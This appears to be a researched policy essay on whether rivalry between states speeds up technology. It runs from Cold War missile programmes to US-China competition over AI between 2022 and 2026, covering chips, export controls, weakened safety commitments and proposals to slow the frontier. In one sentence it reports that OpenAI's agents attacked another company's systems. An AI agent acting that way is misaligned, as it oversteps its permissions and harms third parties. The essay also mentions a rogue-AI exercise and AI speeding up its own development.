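The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957, and Sputnik seemed to confirm that it was ahead. A year later, US intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting about his missile production, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. After the first spy satellites photographed Soviet territory, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

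By then the mistake had affected American plans. The Navy had intended to have its Polaris submarine missile ready in 1963, but after Sputnik it moved the date up to 1960. It met the new date partly by accepting a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of the 1,500 it had originally wanted. Engineers later discovered that a faulty safety device would have stopped many of the early warheads from exploding.

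Kennedy sped up both Polaris and the land-based Minuteman in early 1961. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines, long after officials knew that any missile gap was in their favour. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. Decision-makers rarely say so plainly what they would have done otherwise, but McNamara had a reputation to protect. The build-up also had other supporters, including defence contractors, members of Congress, and the Air Force and Navy, which were competing for the nuclear mission.

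The Soviet Union responded with its own build-up and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around the end of the decade. The false American belief that the Soviets were ahead had helped to produce a real Soviet lead, much as Richardson's equations would predict. The episode is better evidence that rivalry increases the number of weapons than that it produces new technology, since both American missiles were under development before the alarm peaked.

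### When urgency brought little speed

Famous races give a misleading picture because people remember the ones that produced something. The US military spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1958 a leading aviation magazine wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying one. The report helped the programme's supporters, but the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew remained a problem, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983 to protect the country from Soviet missiles, cost around $30 billion in its first decade without deploying a missile shield in space.

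Rivalry also does little to speed up slow procedures. The Air Force put the first Minutemen on alert in October 1962, less than five years after the programme's approval. It signed the main development contract for their replacement, the Sentinel, in 2020, and the first ones are not due until the 2030s. By 2024 the estimated cost had risen by 81%, to $141 billion. The programme has remained slow even though concern about Chinese and Russian nuclear forces has kept it going.

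The closest precedent for AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 1983. Japan had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason and understand speech, and American experts warned that Japan would take over the computer industry. In *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) describe how DARPA's managers, who already wanted a large computing programme, used the Japanese challenge to help sell it to Congress. The case also shows how loosely officials can use the language of a race, since Japan was an economic competitor but a military ally.

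DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years. It promised to demonstrate a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. The vehicle followed a test road but had trouble with shadows and changing light. From 1987 a new manager cut the AI work sharply. The programme did advance parallel computing, in which many processors work on the same problem at once, and DARPA's AI research from this period contributed to a logistics planner that the military used around the Gulf War of 1991. The programme did not come close to general machine intelligence. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals either.

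Technical limits, rather than a lack of money, held both countries back. Researchers relied mainly on hand-written rules, which failed in situations nobody had foreseen. The methods that later succeeded needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, and much of that came from the internet and from chips designed for video games. Competition with a rival led Congress to fund machine intelligence in 1983, but could not have made those chips available 25 years earlier.

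### How far this carries over to AI

Governments were almost the only customers for the Manhattan Project and the space race, so there would have been little development without a rival. AI companies would be racing one another even without a foreign rival, so a foreign rival probably adds less to AI development than it did to those projects.

The estimate by Moretti and colleagues cannot simply be applied to AI either. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $3 billion, it means that an extra $100 million of public money brings about $129 million of private money. That is believable. For AI, treating the Pentagon's narrow total of $11.3 billion as government research and the big cloud companies' $400 billion of capital spending as private research gives:

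10% of 11.3 = 1.13

4.3% of 400 = 17.2

17.2 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 15

For the estimate to hold, each extra dollar from the Pentagon would have to lead companies to spend another $15, though they are already spending as fast as they can find chips and power. The estimate comes from industries in which government accounted for a much larger share of spending, and it probably doesn't apply where that share is so small.

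Shortages are another reason progress can lag behind spending. If companies spend 20% more on chips but factories can make only 5% more of them, the average price rises by about 14% (1.20 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.14), and most of the extra money goes to chip makers. The same can happen with researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that because federal research money partly raises scientists' pay, conventional estimates of its effect could be 30–50% too high. Moretti and colleagues, by contrast, found that defence money led companies to employ more researchers and did not just raise existing researchers' pay. Which result fits AI better depends on how quickly new specialists can be trained and how much of their work AI models can do.

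A government in a hurry can relieve shortages in ways that companies cannot. When the Manhattan Project lacked copper for its magnets, the Treasury lent it some 14,000 tons of silver, and the project could claim materials ahead of almost every other wartime user. A modern equivalent would be giving data centres priority for electricity, which would leave less for other users.

The missile gap is a warning that AI rivals may misjudge each other's capabilities. Satellites could settle the dispute over Soviet missiles by counting launchers. They can also find data centres, but not the algorithms and unreleased models inside them. A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

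Rivalry's effect on AI also depends on what is holding AI back. Rivalry sped up technology most when people already knew roughly how to reach the goal but lacked money, factories and priority, as with the atomic bomb after 1941, penicillin and the moon landing. It did little for machine intelligence in the 1980s, when researchers lacked the right methods and computers. AI in the 2020s looks more like the earlier successes, because companies have made much of their progress by applying known methods with more computing power. While that continues, rivalry could speed up AI to the extent that it gets more chips and power plants built.

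## AI companies and governments since 2022: is rivalry speeding them up?

Besides getting more chips and power plants built, rivalry between states could lead companies to release models earlier or test them less, and governments to reject proposals to slow down. American AI companies also race one another, so their haste alone is poor evidence that a foreign rival is speeding them up. The evidence is strong where someone changed a decision and cited the foreign rival as the reason, and the change had a visible effect. It is moderate where the effect is unclear, and weak where AI development merely sped up while the two countries competed.

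### Chips and revenue

Growth in AI computing power was fastest just after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than this recent rate, by 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

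Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip, none of which China caused. The rivalry between the US and Chinese governments intensified later, with DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy a year after that, and by then growth had slowed. This timing counts against the idea that state rivalry sets the pace, but it is not conclusive. Growing 2.5-fold from a large base takes far more factories and electricity than growing sixfold from a small one, so growth might have slowed even more without the rivalry.

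Customer demand is a simpler explanation than rivalry with China. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Companies growing that fast have reason to buy as many chips as they can get, regardless of what China does.

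In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Companies might risk spending this much because they fear losing a market to one another. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the industry as "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". The chip figures are therefore weak evidence that rivalry between states speeds up AI.

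### How companies reacted to Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek

American companies have often changed their plans in response to one another. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company released a rival chatbot within months. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red after Google's Gemini 3 did well, and put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

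The clearest test of a Chinese competitor's effect came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, four days later, but DeepSeek hardly changed the date, since Altman had said ten days before his post that the model would come in a couple of weeks. DeepSeek may have affected who could use it, as o3-mini was the first reasoning model OpenAI offered to people without a subscription.

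Investors sold Nvidia shares partly because they expected cheaper models to need fewer chips, but Alphabet and Amazon announced larger spending plans within two weeks, both citing customer demand. This is moderate evidence that a Chinese competitor affects what American companies release and what they charge, and weak evidence that it makes them develop AI faster.

### Why Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

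METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that number very uncertain too.

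The estimate leaves limited room for other causes. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, then:

Extra pace: 2 − 1 = 1

Part due to AI: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Pace without AI's help: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

Factors other than Anthropic's use of AI, including any new fear of China, can account for at most a 20% increase in pace, unless that fear is why Anthropic uses AI so heavily. METR mainly examined whether progress had accelerated and how much of the change was due to AI, so its work does not settle the company's motives. Because METR measured a change in pace, any speedup that rivalry caused at Anthropic before October 2025 is part of the baseline.

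The doubling is fairly well supported but hard to check from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for one index of test scores. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows up clearly only when the index includes models that Anthropic has not released. The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls little weight, and faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments to finish.

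Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Fear of competitors reduced what the public could learn about a possible danger, which is an example of race dynamics. McCandlish did not distinguish American competitors from Chinese ones.

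An earlier acceleration also has a technical explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up around the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced these models in September 2024, before any Chinese company had one. Both accelerations are weak evidence that state rivalry speeds up AI progress.

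### Government money and permits

The US government has put much less money into AI than private investors have. Its largest contribution to AI hardware was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States. That money, spread over several years, is about a tenth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. Competition with China was an explicit motive for the law, which restricted recipients from expanding advanced chip production there.

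Private money also pays for Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced with Trump in January 2025. The companies promised up to $500 billion over four years. Trump called China a competitor at the announcement and offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. His backing may have made investors more confident, but OpenAI was already looking for sites and money before he took office.

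Policymakers cite China more prominently as a reason to speed up permits. Trump's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China quickly expanded its grid. On the same day, he ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and open federal land to them. President Biden had also offered federal land for data centres in his last week in office. The concern about electricity has some basis, as Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing.

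Faster permits could have a real but limited effect. Suppose they brought all new computing capacity forward by three months. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's additions would be about 26% larger than they would otherwise have been:

2.5^(3 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.26

After that one-off gain, growth would continue at the old rate. The calculation also assumes there are enough chips to fill the buildings, and it leaves out the state and local approvals that federal orders cannot provide.

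Trump has also cited rivalry as a reason to prevent regulation. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he described the country as in a race with its adversaries, and in May 2026 he dropped a safety review because he feared it would help Chinese companies. California's law on frontier AI has nevertheless been in force since January 2026. There is strong evidence that rivalry changed federal policy, but only moderate evidence that these changes sped up AI progress.

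### Shorter tests and weaker promises

AI developers have several times loosened a safety practice while under pressure from competitors, but those competitors were usually American. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o a day before Google's annual conference. The Washington Post later reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

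These reports rely largely on anonymous staff, and shorter testing is not necessarily worse. Written policies are better evidence. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework does not distinguish between American and Chinese competitors.

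In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not, and promised regular public reports on its models' risks instead. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, argued that a pause by Anthropic would not help anyone, and told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case of a developer naming competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment, but the competitors could be American.

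Google cited foreign rivalry more explicitly when, in February 2025, it removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The decision helped the United States but also opened a market for Google, and it concerned how customers use AI rather than how quickly Google develops it.

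Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull the others towards safer practices. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

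There is strong evidence that competition in general weakens safety commitments, but only weak evidence that competition with China does. The two may still be connected, because a company that has to satisfy investors can describe its hurry as patriotic, which is harder to criticise than trying to beat a commercial rival such as Google.

### What export controls do to Chinese computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed its policy several times. Nvidia first made weaker chips that complied with the rules. In April 2025, Washington restricted one of these, the H20. Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Trump later allowed some sales again, including sales of the stronger H200.

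China's largest AI data centres remain small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which was then the world's largest. Horinger's 170 megawatts come to about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2, so the Chinese site gets only about 40% as much computing from each megawatt:

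7% ÷ 18% ≈ 0.4

China's advantage in electricity can make up for some of this inefficiency, but not for a shortage of chips. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, a site with 7% of the record is a little over two years behind:

log₂(1 ÷ 0.07) × 7 ≈ 27 months

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still only about 12% of what Colossus 2 already has.

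The gap in chip production is wider than the gap between these two sites. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, an advantage of about 200 to 1 in total computing. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it would still lead by about 99 to 1.

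These numbers are the strongest argument for the export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 sites like Horinger. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

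### Half a year behind in models

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag would be years if it depended only on computing power. Goujon and colleagues rate the United States and China as equal in models.

Some of the difference comes from chips that the controls did not stop. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, about half the estimated cost of Horinger. Companies can also rent computing power abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many AI supercomputers are available through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them. According to Stan's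 *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei wants Washington to crack down on both smuggling and remote access.

Chinese developers also learned to use limited hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and its engineers rewrote low-level software to work around the slower connections between chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Scarcity gave DeepSeek a strong reason to look for such savings, although American companies look for them too.

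Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, may be another shortcut. It is usually cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill Claude and GPT. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the method. If American officials are right, some of China's speed depends on America's, and a slowdown at the frontier would slow its followers too. That would weaken the argument that the United States must hurry because China will not wait.

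### Do the controls slow the race or intensify it?

The main argument against the controls is that they make China build its own chip industry sooner. Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, and analysts expect its share to fall to around 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The analysts attribute the fall to American restrictions and to Beijing's push for domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. The two governments' rules also conflict, because Chinese customers may use H200s only inside China under US rules, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

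Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were already running popular models and beginning to train them. But Chinese developers did not choose these chips freely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Beijing had wanted to make its own chips well before 2022, and the US export controls gave it a captive market and a stronger argument for doing so.

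Both sides of the debate can therefore be right about different periods. There is strong evidence that the controls hold back Chinese computing power now. There is also moderate evidence that they encourage China to build its own chips, which may help create a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s.

Neither effect necessarily slows the American companies at the frontier. In some of the formal models, a leader slows down when its lead is larger. Amodei hopes for something similar, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only as far as the US lead allows. Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). So far, there is no sign that the controls have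 given Washington time that it wants to use for safety.

The controls also complicate cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told NPR that an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the chips. Lee thinks each government wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over it.

### Amodei's proposal and Trump's refusal

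On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July. His plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

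Amodei rejects a pause in training, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He told CBS News that China's response was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. He also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly supported his essay but did not address its demands on China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

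Beijing objected to those demands. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. Karpf, a critic outside China, also questions Amodei's motives, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

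Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared. He called the campaign for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". This is the best evidence since 2022 that rivalry between states keeps AI moving fast, because the heads of four leading American developers had expressed support for a slower pace and the president refused, citing China.

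This does not prove that AI would otherwise have slowed. The companies had backed a general idea, not a binding limit, and they could have taken more of the steps without Trump. He may also have been thinking of the stock market, since shares in AI companies had fallen after the warnings. TVN24 cites a report in The Guardian that he is especially sensitive to such falls.

His claim about winning is also disputable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the competition into five contests: developing AGI, adopting AI in the economy, dominating the world market, applying AI to military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom in safety. A country that reaches AGI second could still win overall if the first country has more accidents. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, but they show why a leader might lose by hurrying even if no catastrophe occurs.

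### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks at their Washington summit in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical on the main points. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) describe claims from that meeting that are harder to establish.

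| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | In both governments' September texts |
| A channel for AI incidents | In both governments' September texts |
| A memorandum on military crisis communications | In China's September statement, as something the two sides agreed to sign |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | In the White House text, while China's version has "AI" |
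| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks in November, without details |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in no written statement from the talks |

The two written commitments on AI are about communication, and neither limits how fast anyone may develop it. An incident channel could still be valuable. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who suspected a rogue AI wanted to contact Beijing immediately, and with a working channel they would not need to improvise one during an attack. Whether the channel will work is uncertain, and after an earlier summit in May, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already questioned the promise of new channels for dialogue.

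Bessent's claim would be important if the two governments wrote it down. They did so for a narrower case in November 2024, when their accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise covering all military decisions made with AI would be much harder to define or verify. Xi has spoken consistently about human control, including at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before that summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

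### Later proposals for limits

American companies have kept making proposals without waiting for an agreement with China. In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace at the frontier. Later that month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only with adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They favoured setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

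Kaplan replied on December 4, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, since that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. The disagreement is technical and has little to do with China, and it shows that even companies that want a limit have trouble defining one.

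American competition law is another domestic obstacle to an agreement to slow down. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The claims are unproven, but they give company lawyers a reason for caution. A slowdown agreement would probably face this problem even if China had no AI industry.

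Other governments want a wider agreement. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the plan has a better chance of reaching the main rivals than an agreement among democracies would. But the compact is only a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so long negotiations could also delay Britain's own rules.
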